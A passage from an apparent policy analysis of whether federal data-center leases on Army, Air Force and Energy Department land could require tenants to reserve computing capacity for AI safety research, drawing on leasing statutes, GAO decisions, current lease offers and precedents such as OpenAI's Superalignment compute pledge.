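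Rent on the land would cover only a small part of a 10 percent set-aside. If the $10 million site from the earlier example rents for 6 percent of its value, the rent is $600,000 a year. At IFP's 2024 figure of about $11,250 a year per accelerator, that would cover 53 accelerators. The set-aside would contain 5,000, worth about $56 million a year. Fair market value is a minimum, so the Army may ask for more, but it would be hard to describe the other 4,947 accelerators as rent. The legal basis for requiring them would be the secretary's general power to set terms in the public interest.

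The Army could not easily pay the difference. The same statute forbids a lease that commits the Defense Department to paying more than $500,000 a year, which would cover about 44 chips. The Army could buy computing time under a separate contract, but then federal purchasing rules would apply and Congress would have to provide the money.

The Energy Department has more room to bargain, because it can charge less than market value for land at facilities that are being closed or reconfigured. It could waive the rent in return for compute, but waiving $600,000 of rent would not persuade anyone to give up $56 million of compute. The department's 2025 offer of land at Idaho National Laboratory already invited applicants to discuss "providing computational resources," according to Mondaq's *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*.

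### Passing the compute to outside researchers

It is less clear whether an agency may give the compute to a university. Several items on the military list, including new buildings, utilities and maintenance, must be for the secretary. The item for "other services" does not say this, so a lawyer could argue that services to outside researchers count. But a judge might find that such services are not payment because the agency itself receives nothing.

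The reservation also raises a constitutional problem, because agencies may spend only what Congress appropriates. The miscellaneous receipts statute, which the Army broke at Picatinny, requires them to turn over to the Treasury any money they receive for the government. These rules stop an agency from creating programs that Congress never voted for. An Air Force office that handed out $56 million of computing time a year would in effect be running a grant program, no matter what it was called in the lease.

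A 1990 GAO decision rejected a proposal similar to a set-aside. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted to let companies that broke its rules fund university research on nuclear safety instead of paying a fine. GAO concluded that the Commission had no power to do this, even though the money would have gone straight to the universities. By the same reasoning, an agency that gives up rent so that a tenant can support AI safety research is giving away money that belongs to the Treasury.

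But not everything of value counts as money the government has received. When the Agriculture Department moved two offices to Kansas City, its landlord's price included two years of "free rent." GAO (2023) found no violation, because no agency had received any funds. The comparison is only partial, since the government was the tenant and kept the benefit for itself.

The safest arrangement would probably be for the tenant to pay full market rent in cash and, under a separate lease term, open a share of its compute to qualified researchers. The agency would never own the computing time or choose who gets it. The lease would then resemble one that requires a tenant to protect a wetland, a requirement that costs the tenant money but does not usually look like an appropriation.

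This arrangement has two weaknesses. A lease with a 10 percent set-aside is worth less to bidders, so an appraiser might reduce the fair market rent and the Treasury would lose money after all, though the loss would be small on a site that rents for $600,000 a year. The larger problem is who chooses the projects. The agency's legal position is stronger when it has less control, but a tenant that makes the choice may prefer researchers who help its products and are unlikely to embarrass it. An independent panel could choose instead, under rules set in the lease.

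An agency could also give the compute only to researchers it already supports. The Energy Department has broad authority to sign cooperative agreements with private organizations, and until September 2030 it may use especially flexible contracts for research and demonstration projects. If Congress has already funded a program on AI reliability, giving that program's researchers more computing time is easier to defend than starting a new program. The extra time would still add to the budget Congress set, so the department's lawyers would want a statute that allows the payment in kind.

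### How far the condition may reach

Neither leasing statute requires every term to concern the land. A term may serve the public interest, and a secretary could reasonably find that safer AI does. But if the agency wants to count the compute as a service under the military list, the service must relate to activities on the leased property. Compute from the data center on the base easily meets that requirement, while compute from the same company's data center in another state does not, even if it would be just as useful to researchers and cheaper to provide.

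When someone needs a permit to build on their own land, the Supreme Court requires any condition on the permit to be closely connected to the harm the project might cause and roughly proportional to it. That test probably does not apply to a bidder for a federal lease, because the bidder has no right to the government's land and can decline the terms. It could apply if the government demanded compute in return for a building permit at a private coal plant, and some of IFP's proposed compute zones would use such sites.

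Courts also give the government more freedom when it manages its own property and contracts than when it regulates other people's conduct. A federal appeals court in Washington drew this distinction in two labor cases. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), it struck down President Clinton's order against contracting with companies that permanently replaced striking workers. The court held that the order regulated labor relations in conflict with federal labor law, although Clinton defended it as a purchasing policy. In *Building and Construction Trades Department v. Allbaugh* (2002), the same court upheld President George W. Bush's order on labor agreements in federally funded construction, partly because it applied only to contractors' work on those projects.

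A set-aside of compute at the leased site is more like Bush's order, while a compute floor in the lease that also covers the tenant's other sites would be more like Clinton's. The comparison is inexact, because Clinton's order conflicted with an existing labor statute and no federal statute appears to fix how much safety research a company must do. Still, an agency would have a much weaker legal case for a floor than for a set-aside.

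A tenant on federal land keeps its right to free speech. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Reserving chips for research does not require the tenant to believe anything, but a lease that made the tenant endorse the government's view of AI risk, or let officials block unwelcome results, would risk a lawsuit.

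### Lease, executive order or statute

An agency could write a set-aside into its next lease without waiting for the President or Congress. Once signed, the clause would bind the tenant as a contract, and a new president could not cancel it just by revoking an order. The Army's recent leases already give it inspection rights, as Perkins Coie notes, and a developer that filed false reports could face fraud liability or lose the right to federal contracts. Requiring a tenant to make up missed hours later would help researchers more than a cash penalty, which would go to the Treasury.

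The tenant and a later administration could easily agree to remove the clause, since the tenant would gladly give it up and the administration might have no interest in keeping it. Researchers who lost access probably could not sue unless the lease gave them rights of their own. Military leases let the secretary cancel at any time unless he or she waives that power. Lenders will want the waiver, which would make it harder for the secretary to threaten to end the lease.

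The military would have to tell bidders about the term in advance. It must generally hold a competition for any lease longer than a year or worth more than $100,000, and a losing bidder may be able to challenge the result. GAO has heard such challenges when the rent includes services to the agency. Inside Government Contracts' *GAO Reaffirms Protest Jurisdiction Over Mixed Transaction Leases But Questions Remain* (2014) describes one in which the Navy offered about 99,500 square feet in San Diego in return for maintenance work. A company that lost because the Army preferred a rival's promise of research compute could argue that the Army had valued the promise unfairly.

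Congress might not hear about an individual lease. The U.S. Code requires reports to the armed services committees on leases of military land with a fair rental value above $750,000 a year. The site in the example rents for $600,000, so the Army could sign a lease that includes $56 million of compute without having to report it under this rule.

An executive order would cover many agencies at once and take effect quickly, but it cannot give them powers that Congress has withheld. Biden's order therefore required its terms only where the departments had the authority to impose them. It was revoked before the January 2026 target date for starting construction. An order works best if agencies sign leases quickly, since those leases can outlast it, but moving quickly leaves less time to settle how a set-aside would work.

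A statute is the strongest but slowest route. Only Congress can create a clear exception to the money-only rule or decide that outside researchers may receive the compute. A defense bill is a likely place for such a provision. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) reports that the 2026 defense act already gives the defense secretary duties over data centers on military bases. Federal News Network's *House NDAA provision could derail Army data center projects* (2026) reports that a House amendment proposed in June 2026 would bar data-center leases to companies that use Chinese components, and that an Army official warned this would drive developers away. A compute set-aside would face the same objection, that it would drive developers away.

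A short clause could settle most of the doubts. The following is an illustration, not a bill or existing law:

> Notwithstanding section 1302 of title 40 and section 3302 of title 31, an agency leasing Federal land for a data center may require the lessee to reserve part of the site's computing capacity for AI safety research, may accept that capacity as rent, and may provide it to researchers outside the Government without further appropriation.

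The two section numbers refer to the money-only rule and the miscellaneous receipts statute. "Part of the site's computing capacity" limits the duty to the leased land, where the government's position as landlord is strongest. The phrase also means working computers rather than empty floor space. "May" lets an agency leave the term out. If Congress wanted the requirement to survive a change of president, it would have to write "shall" and set a minimum percentage.

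The words "without further appropriation" would probably cause the most trouble, because they let an agency distribute something valuable without an annual vote. Congress could instead limit the compute to projects in research programs it already funds. That would keep its control over spending but exclude many of the outsiders with odd ideas whom Rosenblatt wants the government to support.

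## Leases on offer: what the government receives for its land

The Army, the Air Force and the Energy Department all want private data centers on their land. In return, the Army will accept computing power and the Air Force wants cash, while the Energy Department's announcements are mostly about new power plants and jobs. As of 4 December 2026, none of their published offers appears to reserve compute for safety research. The Army's offer is the closest precedent because the Army asks the developer for part of the data center's capacity.

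### Land for compute at two Army bases

In January 2026 the U.S. Army's *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026) invited bids for 50-year leases at four installations: Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, Fort Bragg in North Carolina, and two Texas bases, Fort Bliss and Fort Hood. The tenant would pay for the data center, run it, and eventually remove it and restore the land. Rent could be "in-kind, cash, or a combination thereof," worth at least the fair market value set by the Army's appraisal. The Army's stated objective is to "maximize the financial return." The notice does not list computing power as a form of rent or include any research requirement.

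Bidders had to accept the main terms of a sample lease as written. This would help a set-aside, because every bidder would price the same clause and none could bargain it away. But the Army kept the right to renegotiate the amount of rent with the winner after the competition, so the two could settle a payment in compute privately. The Army could also pass over the highest offer, which would let it choose a bidder that promised research compute over one that promised more money.

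The U.S. Army announced two winners on 26 March in *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*. Carlyle, an investment firm, got the exclusive right to negotiate for about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss. CyrusOne, a data-center operator owned by funds of the investment firms KKR and BlackRock, got the same right for about 1,201 acres at Dugway. The Army expected the Fort Bliss site to begin operating in fiscal year 2027 and the Dugway site in 2029.

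In exchange for each lease, the Army is to receive a dedicated portion of the computing power for its AI-driven weapons and decision-making systems, according to The Washington Times (2026). Bisnow's *Army Taps KKR And Carlyle For $4B Of Data Centers On U.S* describes this as a percentage of each facility's capacity. An Army spokesman confirmed in CoStar's *Pentagon’s real estate mission* that the terms include payment in kind and that developers may sell the remaining capacity. The Army does not appear to have published the percentage.

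Even a small percentage would be a lot of compute. Bisnow puts the Fort Bliss project at 2.5 to 3 gigawatts and Dugway at 1 gigawatt. At the lower figure for Fort Bliss, 1 percent is 25 megawatts, enough for 12,500 accelerators at the 2 kilowatts each used in the earlier example. That is 2.5 times what a 10 percent set-aside would provide at a 100-megawatt Air Force site.

So far the bargain is mainly a plan. In *Rep. Escobar Letter to SECARMY on Fort Bliss Data Center*, Representative Veronica Escobar (2026) wrote on 21 May that the Army expected to start its environmental review soon after "the signing of the term sheet." The two sides had apparently not yet signed that preliminary document, and it is unclear whether they have signed a lease since. The negotiations show that large investors will discuss giving a federal landlord part of their compute, but they do not yet show that the landlord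 will receive it.

### Why the Army's share is different from a set-aside

The Army will use its share for its own mission. This avoids much of the legal doubt about passing compute to outsiders and gives the Army a reason to enforce the lease. The Army would lose nothing if chips meant for a university group didn't arrive, but its officers will complain if the chips for a planning system they need are a year late.

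Safety researchers would also compete with the Army for the same capacity. Suppose the Army negotiates a 5 percent share and wants all of it for military systems. A further 5 percent for researchers would double what the developer gives up. The developer would then want cheaper land or some other concession, and the Army would be making that concession for research it had not asked for.

The Army could avoid this by using part of its own share to test whether the AI in its weapons and planning systems behaves as intended. Such tests could count as safety research and would need no extra capacity from the developer. But they would focus on military uses, the results might be secret, and the Army could move the chips to other work at any time. Researchers' access to compute would be much less secure than under a lease term that reserved a fixed amount for them.

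Rent in compute is also hard to value. Analysts told CoStar that payment in kind makes a project's income less predictable than cash rent does. In DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations*, Jason Walter, an economist at the University of Tulsa, called the option "concerning," partly because it could further complicate local taxation. Without a published percentage, outsiders cannot judge whether the Army has received fair market value. A set-aside would have the same problem unless the lease made the share public.

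### Nine more bases, with power first

The Army's newest offer puts less emphasis on compute. Its request for proposals of 19 November 2026 covers nine bases, including Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington and Fort Bragg, and closes on 18 January 2027. Tenants get an initial lease of 25 years, half the term in the earlier January offer. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reports that the Army will reject proposals for data centers alone, but it will consider proposals for power plants alone.

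Under this offer, the tenant must supply the base with backup electricity as part of the rent, according to Holland & Knight's *Army's New SCI RFP Invites Power And Data Center Lease Proposals* (2026). The tenant must also build whatever the base needs to receive that electricity. The backup supply must last 14 days, and the Army prefers tenants who can sustain it for up to 90. The Army still prefers payment in kind to cash, but it does not promise to buy power or computing capacity, so the tenant must find customers for both.

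A bidder can therefore give the Army what it wants most without building a data center. If the Army added a 10 percent set-aside, a company unsure whether to build a data center alongside its power plant might build only the power plant. Researchers would then get no compute from the set-aside, and the Army would lose the combined project it prefers.

The Army's first preference is for physically isolated data centers built for classified work, ahead of large commercial sites for AI. Many researchers, such as university groups without security clearances, could hardly use a classified site, and researchers who did get in might be unable to publish. A set-aside for outsiders would need a separate, unclassified part of the site.

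The shorter lease makes a set-aside easier to plan because it covers fewer generations of chips. With equipment replaced every three to five years, a 25-year lease covers roughly five to eight generations, while a 50-year lease covers at least ten. However, the main lease terms are again not negotiable, so a set-aside at these nine bases would probably have to be written into the documents before bidding closes in January.

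Holland & Knight also reports that the Army won't let a tenant pledge the land as security for a loan and will generally reject loans that restrict its right to end the lease. Any transfer to a new owner needs the Army's approval, which would let it confirm that the buyer accepts a set-aside. Lenders already face considerable risk under these terms, and a duty to reserve compute would increase it.

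### Cash for the Air Force

The Department of the Air Force asks for at least fair market value in its 2025 request for proposals, which includes Arnold Air Force Base in Tennessee. It later offered 4,700 acres at three installations in Alaska: Joint Base Elmendorf-Richardson, Eielson Air Force Base and Clear Space Force Station. Bids were due on 29 June 2026. CoStar reports that the Air Force, unlike the Army, wants the rent in cash.

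Cash rent would not help safety researchers, because the law reserves the money mainly for military buildings, land and utilities. To give researchers compute, the Air Force would have to start accepting it as rent, as the Army does, or require tenants to set some aside for them in addition to paying cash. Tenants would bid on the second kind of lease only if the site had some other advantage, such as early access to power.

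A set-aside would also have to account for phased construction. Arnold Air Force Base's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* says the Air Force will consider a smaller first phase if the project is structured to reach 100 megawatts "in a reasonable timeframe." If that phase is 20 megawatts, a 10 percent set-aside would give researchers 1,000 accelerators, rather than the 5,000 it would provide at 100 megawatts. If the lease applied the set-aside only once the project reached full size, researchers might get no accelerators for years, and would never get any if the developer didn't build the later phases.

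### Power plants for the Energy Department

The Energy Department listed 16 sites in April 2025 and later moved ahead with four of them, including the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*. The department's invitation to discuss computing resources at Idaho National Laboratory was much weaker than a lease condition, because an applicant could discuss the idea, decline and presumably still win.

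In July 2026 the Department of Energy announced a project at Paducah, Kentucky, where the government used to enrich uranium. The project is modeled on an earlier one at Portsmouth, Ohio. *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access and Power* (2026) names Brookfield, an investment firm, as developer and operator of a 1.8-gigawatt campus. NextEra Energy is to build 2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage, with surplus electricity going to the regional grid. The department expects construction to finish in 2031. It promises 600 permanent jobs and higher local tax revenue, but the announcement does not state a rent or reserve any compute for the department or for researchers.

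Paducah looks like a missed opportunity to reserve compute for research. The plant closed in 2013 and the Department of Energy is still cleaning it up, so the site seems to fit the law that lets the department charge less than market value for land at closing facilities and take payment in kind. The department may have negotiated a research term without announcing it, but it had little reason to hide one when people were asking what the public would get from the project.

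In July 2026, the department's nuclear security agency chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River for a 1-gigawatt data center with about 2 gigawatts of generation. The selection was not a final award, so the agency might still be able to ask for compute.

| Offer | Developer | Planned size | What the government would receive | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
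| Army, Fort Bliss | Carlyle | 2.5 to 3 GW | Part of the compute, percentage unpublished | Term sheet apparently unsigned in May 2026 |
| Army, Dugway | CyrusOne | 1 GW | Part of the compute, percentage unpublished | Exclusive negotiations from March 2026 |
| Army, nine bases | Not yet chosen | Depends on bids | Backup power, with total rent at market value or more | Bids due 18 January 2027 |
| Air Force, 2025 offer | Varies by base | At least 100 MW, in phases if necessary | At least fair market value | Requested proposals in October 2025 |
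| Air Force, Alaska | Depends on bids | Depends on bids | Cash rent at fair market value | Bids due 29 June 2026 |
| Energy Department, Paducah | Brookfield | 1.8 GW | Surplus power for the grid, rent not announced | Developer chosen by July 2026 |
| Energy Department, Savannah River | Amentum and partners | 1 GW | Terms under negotiation | Negotiator chosen in July 2026 |

### Passing the duty to whoever owns the chips

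Carlyle, Brookfield and Amentum are not AI companies and may never own an accelerator at these sites. Brookfield was still talking to possible users of the Paducah campus when the department announced the project, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026). A spokesperson estimated that about 30 percent of the $100 billion cost would go to construction and power, and the rest to equipment such as servers and chips.

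A 10 percent share of the whole project would therefore be about $3 billion of buildings and power and $7 billion of equipment. If Brookfield's customers buy the equipment, a clause that binds only Brookfield would secure just the buildings and power. Researchers would have 180 megawatts of powered space but would need $7 billion to equip it.

The Paducah figures also cast doubt on the size of the Army projects. Construction and power there cost about $17 billion per gigawatt, excluding chips. Bisnow's headline gives $4 billion for Fort Bliss and Dugway together. At the Paducah rate, that would pay for about a quarter of a gigawatt, while the plans call for 3.5 to 4 gigawatts. Perhaps the $4 billion covers only a first phase. Either way, the Army's percentage will apply to what the developers actually build.

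DC BLOX, which builds data centers and fiber networks, describes itself as the digital infrastructure partner in Amentum's consortium at Savannah River. A duty to reserve compute might therefore have to pass from the government to Amentum, then to DC BLOX, and then to an AI company that none of them has yet named.

The lease could include a flow-down clause, which would require the developer to copy the duty into every contract for space at the site. Federal landlords already use something similar. Holland & Knight warns that the battery restrictions in the Army's November offer may apply to suppliers at every level. But making a supplier avoid certain batteries is much easier than making a customer give up a tenth of its accelerators, and the customer can look for space at a private site instead.

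The clause would also need to specify when the reserved accelerators must be running and who replaces them. A customer's contract may well be shorter than the land lease, and the customer will probably take its chips when it leaves. The agency would therefore want to approve each new contract before the developer signs it. It would also want the right to enforce the duty directly against the AI company, since the developer may be reluctant to sue its own customer.

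When a site has several customers, the reserve may also be split into groups too small for some experiments. Suppose five companies each rent a fifth of a 100-megawatt data center and reserve 10 percent of their own chips. Researchers would get 5,000 accelerators in total, but in five separate groups of 1,000, possibly of different makes. An experiment that needs 3,000 linked accelerators couldn't run on any of them. It would be better for one company to host the whole reserve and the others to share its cost, but the developer would have to arrange this before renting out the building.

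The developer could instead buy the reserved accelerators and recover the cost through higher rents. Researchers would then have one supplier, and the AI companies would not have to give outsiders access to their machines. But a firm like Carlyle would need to hire a company to run a computing service for scientists, and researchers using the chips would get no special access to the AI companies' unreleased models.

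### Land without enough power

The Energy Department's search for sites and the Army's turn toward power plants make sense in light of a 2026 RAND study. Its researchers evaluated 12 military sites, compared them with 17 Energy Department sites, and estimated the cost, in today's money, of powering a 1-gigawatt data center at each of 31 locations. They modeled four ways of generating the electricity, then varied the data center's size, borrowing costs and cooling needs to see whether the rankings held.

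Nearly every site needs major new power generation. Locations in the Southwest did best in most scenarios, and several in the Northeast consistently ranked near the bottom, but no site was best under all conditions. RAND recommends screening sites for power before inviting bids, and planning the energy supply alongside the building rather than after the award.

Judging by the numbers, only about two of the 31 sites were private, too few to show whether a developer would do better on federal land or elsewhere. Private sites can lack power too, but the study does show that federal ownership does not solve that problem. Fort Bliss is in the Southwest, but in April 2026 the Army was still reviewing where the electricity would come from and had made no formal request to the local utility (Texas Tribune, 2026).

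The plots in the Army's newest offer have other drawbacks. Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky has 358 acres and a transmission line but no water distribution system, according to TechRadar. At Tooele Army Depot in Utah, contaminated groundwater restricts drilling, and none of the four parcels at Sierra Army Depot in California is larger than 189 acres. Sites like these might attract few bidders even without a set-aside.

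Developers have already shown some reluctance. The military's 2025 offers had "mixed results," according to National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (2026). The article attributes this to leasing restrictions, environmental reviews and base security when comparable private sites were available. It argues that opposition to data centers in civilian communities has since made bases more attractive. Cook cites an August survey in which about three in five American adults opposed new data centers in their area.

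The Army is wary of adding conditions. It said the proposed ban on Chinese components would drive away more than $1.3 billion in private capital, Mother Jones reported. The Army had an interest in making the ban sound costly, and some tenants could probably comply by changing suppliers. A 10 percent set-aside would reduce the capacity tenants could sell, whichever suppliers they used.

One percentage is unlikely to suit all federal land because sites differ. A site with a gas pipeline, a strong grid connection and several interested developers might support a large set-aside, while the same percentage could leave a remote depot with no bids. The government could set a low minimum and give bidders credit for offering more, so that the share would vary with the site.

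A set-aside would also compete with what nearby communities want from the project. Kentucky Governor Andy Beshear says the Blue Grass project should follow the state's data-center rules even though the land is federal, according to LEX 18's *Beshear*. If the developer used the federal location to avoid property taxes for schools and the county, he asked, "what's the benefit?" Computing time for researchers in another state would not address his concern, and a developer with a limited budget for concessions might prefer to spend it on the school system.

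## The record of earlier pledges and set-asides

Nobody has run a compute set-aside on leased federal land, so the evidence on how one might work comes from other arrangements. OpenAI's 2023 promise of a fifth of its compute to alignment research is the closest match, because it involved a private company's own chips. Governments also give researchers time on public computers, and two federal programs have reserved a fixed percentage of research money for a particular purpose.

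### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), OpenAI announced a new team to look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, would lead it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems.

The announcement describes the compute commitment in two ways. After introducing the team, OpenAI wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we’ve secured to date to this effort," which reads like a budget for the team. Later, it promised the same compute over four years to "the problem of superintelligence alignment" and expected many teams to contribute. It gave no yearly schedule and no way to measure the 20 percent.

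The missing schedule mattered. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, an article for Fortune, cited a person familiar with the team who said it never learned how OpenAI would calculate the figure. It could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent every year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 accelerators by July 2023, an invented number. Each interpretation would then have given alignment researchers the following:

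| Interpretation | Accelerators in each of years 1 to 3 | Accelerators in year 4 | Total accelerator-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent every year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 5 percent every year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 percent for three years, then 17 percent | 1,000 | 17,000 | 20,000 |

The first interpretation would provide four times as much compute as the others. The third fits the research plan OpenAI described, though it sounds like an excuse. The company wanted to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on vast amounts of compute. That plan needs few chips at first and many at the end. However, a company that never intended to deliver could follow the same schedule for three years without anyone being able to tell.

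A lease could avoid this by fixing the amount of compute the tenant must deliver each year. It might let researchers carry unused hours into the next year, since experiments often start late, but it should not let the tenant postpone delivery.

The words "secured to date" also tied the 20 percent to what OpenAI had in July 2023, so the pledge would become a smaller share of the company's compute as it acquired more. Gan reports that Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion. If OpenAI's compute had quadrupled every year, 20 percent of the 2023 amount would have been 5 percent of the total by July 2024 and a little over 1 percent by July 2025. Anthropic grew unusually fast, and spending is only a rough guide to the number of chips, but the share would fall at any company that keeps growing. A lease should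 therefore apply its percentage to whatever is running at the site each year, including later phases.

### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. Sutskever had left and Leike had resigned, and OpenAI moved the roughly 25 remaining members to other work. About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it had never received close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

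According to these people, OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter, and the team's regular allocation was far below the promised share. Researchers could request extra chips between reviews, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn.

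Kahn's sources were anonymous, and the article gives no figure for the compute the team received. But Leike complained publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute." Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Together, these accounts are fairly strong evidence that the team did not get a fifth of the compute while it existed.

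The team still published research, including a December 2023 paper on experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. But one source told Kahn that the lack of compute held back more ambitious ideas. A shortage like this is hard to see from outside, because researchers will turn to projects that need less compute and keep publishing. An agency that judged a set-aside by the number of papers might not notice that the largest experiments never took place.

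When Sutskever left, the team also lost the only person with enough influence to win arguments over its compute, according to Kahn's sources. Outside researchers at a leased data center would have even less influence within the AI company than a cofounder did. They would need either a right to the compute that did not depend on a manager's quarterly approval or an agency willing to argue for them.

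### OpenAI's reply

In a letter dated 22 July 2024, five senators, including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, asked Altman whether OpenAI still planned to honor its commitment (US Senate, 2024). They also asked what steps it was taking to do so or, if it no longer planned to, what percentage of its compute it was devoting to safety research.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied nine days later that the company would keep its promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Kwon wrote that the commitment had always covered safety work throughout the company rather than one team. Altman repeated this the next day in a post reproduced by NDTV, promising at least 20 percent to "safety efforts across the entire company." Neither appears to have said how much compute safety research had used so far. The senators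 had asked for a percentage only if OpenAI had abandoned the promise, which made it easy to avoid giving one.

The reply also broadened the work that could count toward the pledge. In 2023 OpenAI had promised the compute to superintelligence alignment and described the new team's work as additional to what it already did on the safety of ChatGPT, misuse, bias and other risks. If "safety efforts across the entire company" includes that existing work, OpenAI could meet part of its 20 percent without doing anything new. Here the additionality problem arose after the company had made its promise, so a lease would need a definition of safety research that the tenant could not change by itself.

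OpenAI could argue that it has not broken its promise. The four years run until July 2027, other teams may have done work that counts toward it, and the announcement did not guarantee the Superalignment team a particular amount each year. Outsiders cannot settle the question without records of the company's compute use.

OpenAI had made a public promise rather than signed a contract, so the case does not show that a tenant bound by a lease would act the same way. A federal agency could demand missing hours from such a tenant and eventually end the lease. But the tenant would face the same pressure, because whenever compute was short, a manager would have to refuse a paying customer or a product team so that researchers could have their share. If the lease set only an annual total, that manager could offer the researchers whatever time nobody else wanted.

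### The call for a third of AI research budgets

Some scientists want companies to go further than OpenAI promised. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The 25 signatories include computer scientists, legal scholars and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. *Science* published the final version in May 2024, the day before Kahn's article.

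The scientists' third is a share of a budget, which also pays for salaries, data and equipment, while OpenAI's fifth was a share of compute. The scientists also define safety much more broadly. Their list includes finding ways to stop models from deceiving the people who supervise them and testing for dangerous capabilities, but also reducing bias and defending society against cyberattacks that use AI. A company could spend a third of its budget on that list and very little on alignment research.

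Bengio and colleagues describe the one-third figure as comparable to what companies and funders spend on making AI more capable. They don't derive it from an estimate of how much research is needed. They also cite estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety, which suggests that the field is small. But a count of papers doesn't show how much money or compute the work used, and it leaves out research that companies don't publish.

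Compute is only part of what they ask for. They argue that training ever larger models will not solve these problems, which need dedicated research and engineering. They also want regulators to require that outside auditors be able to examine a model's internal workings and train it further, access that compute alone would not provide.

Anthropic spent $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. At the company's one-week estimate of 6 percent, about $360 million of that went to safety. A third would have been almost $2 billion. The comparison is rough because the scientists were writing about whole budgets.

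### What companies disclose about their safety share

Anthropic's 6 percent appears to be the only recent figure of its kind from a large AI company. It is useful but not very reliable. Gan notes that Anthropic plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload," so someone had to label each job as safety work or something else. The share might also be very different in an ordinary week than in the week before a new model's release, when researchers run many safety tests.

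Other disclosures cover research in general. Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. The 2025 estimate for Anthropic is about 60 percent. These figures include some safety work but don't show how much.

The choice of denominator matters. If safety research had taken 6 percent of OpenAI's research compute in both 2024 and 2025, its share of the company's total compute spending would have fallen from 4.5 percent to 3 percent, because more of the total went to other uses such as serving customers. OpenAI could have correctly reported a steady 6 percent even as a critic correctly reported that the safety share had fallen by a third.

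To find out whether a set-aside at a single site adds any safety research, the government needs to know how much the company was doing before it signed the lease. Only Anthropic has published anything close to such a baseline, and its figure covers one week. An agency could ask bidders to include a year of figures in their proposals. But bidders would decide which of their own work counts as safety research, and they would have good reason to report a low number if the agency planned to measure improvement against it.

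### Public computers

Publicly funded computing programs avoid some of these difficulties because a government or a panel of scientists, rather than an AI company, decides who gets computing time. The main American example in AI is the National AI Research Resource pilot. The National Science Foundation started it in 2024 to give researchers and teachers computing power and data, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026).

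Technology companies voluntarily contribute resources for outside researchers to the National AI Research Resource pilot, but they can stop when they need the chips themselves. The CREATE AI Act would make the program permanent. The House Science Committee approved the bill in 2024, and its sponsors had to reintroduce it in 2025.

The pilot serves AI research and education generally. Safe and trustworthy AI was among its first priorities, but the committee's account doesn't give the amount of compute that went to safety research. The pilot is therefore weak evidence for a single-purpose set-aside. A researcher studying how models deceive people may have to compete with one using AI to study proteins, and reviewers have no obvious way to decide which project deserves the compute more.

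In a related project, the National Science Foundation is contributing $75 million and the chipmaker Nvidia $77 million to help the Allen Institute for AI develop open AI models for science. The project would give university groups with reserved accelerators more open models to study, though it isn't about safety. Nvidia has a commercial reason to take part, since scientists who learn to use its chips may buy more of them. A company that rents those chips in a leased data center gets no such benefit from giving some of them up.

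The Energy Department already divides time on its supercomputers by percentage. Its INCITE program offers researchers from universities, companies and government up to 60 percent of the time on machines such as Frontier and Aurora, two of the world's fastest supercomputers, at the department's national laboratories. Expert reviewers assess the proposals, and applicants usually ask for far more time than INCITE has. A separate department competition and the laboratories' own managers allocate most of the rest.

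INCITE is good evidence that a federal agency can run a fair competition for a fixed share of a large computer. It is weaker evidence that reserved compute would be delivered, because the department controls the machines and loses no paying customers when it runs a chemist's job on Frontier. INCITE also awards time for any kind of science, so high demand for it does not mean that enough safety researchers would apply to fill 5,000 accelerators.

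The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is closer in purpose to a set-aside, since all its grants fund alignment research. It began in July 2025 with about £15 million, and its backers include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which offered researchers computing time. The institute chooses the projects with advice from outside experts. Its grants can also pay for staff, whereas a lease that provides only chips might reach few groups beyond those that already have the staff to use them.

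The project's independence is harder to judge because AI companies help fund it, and some of the research may expose weaknesses in their models. The institute's role in choosing projects gives some protection against their influence. A lease that reserves compute for safety research would need a similar safeguard.

Politics can also affect independence. According to the House Science Committee, the Commerce Department ended its contract in 2025 with a separate organization that ran a national semiconductor research center, and a government agency took control of $7.4 billion in research funds. An independent panel that allocated reserved compute could be removed in the same way if its authority came only from a contract with an agency. Giving the panel a role in the lease would make it harder to remove, though the agency and the tenant could still agree to change the lease.

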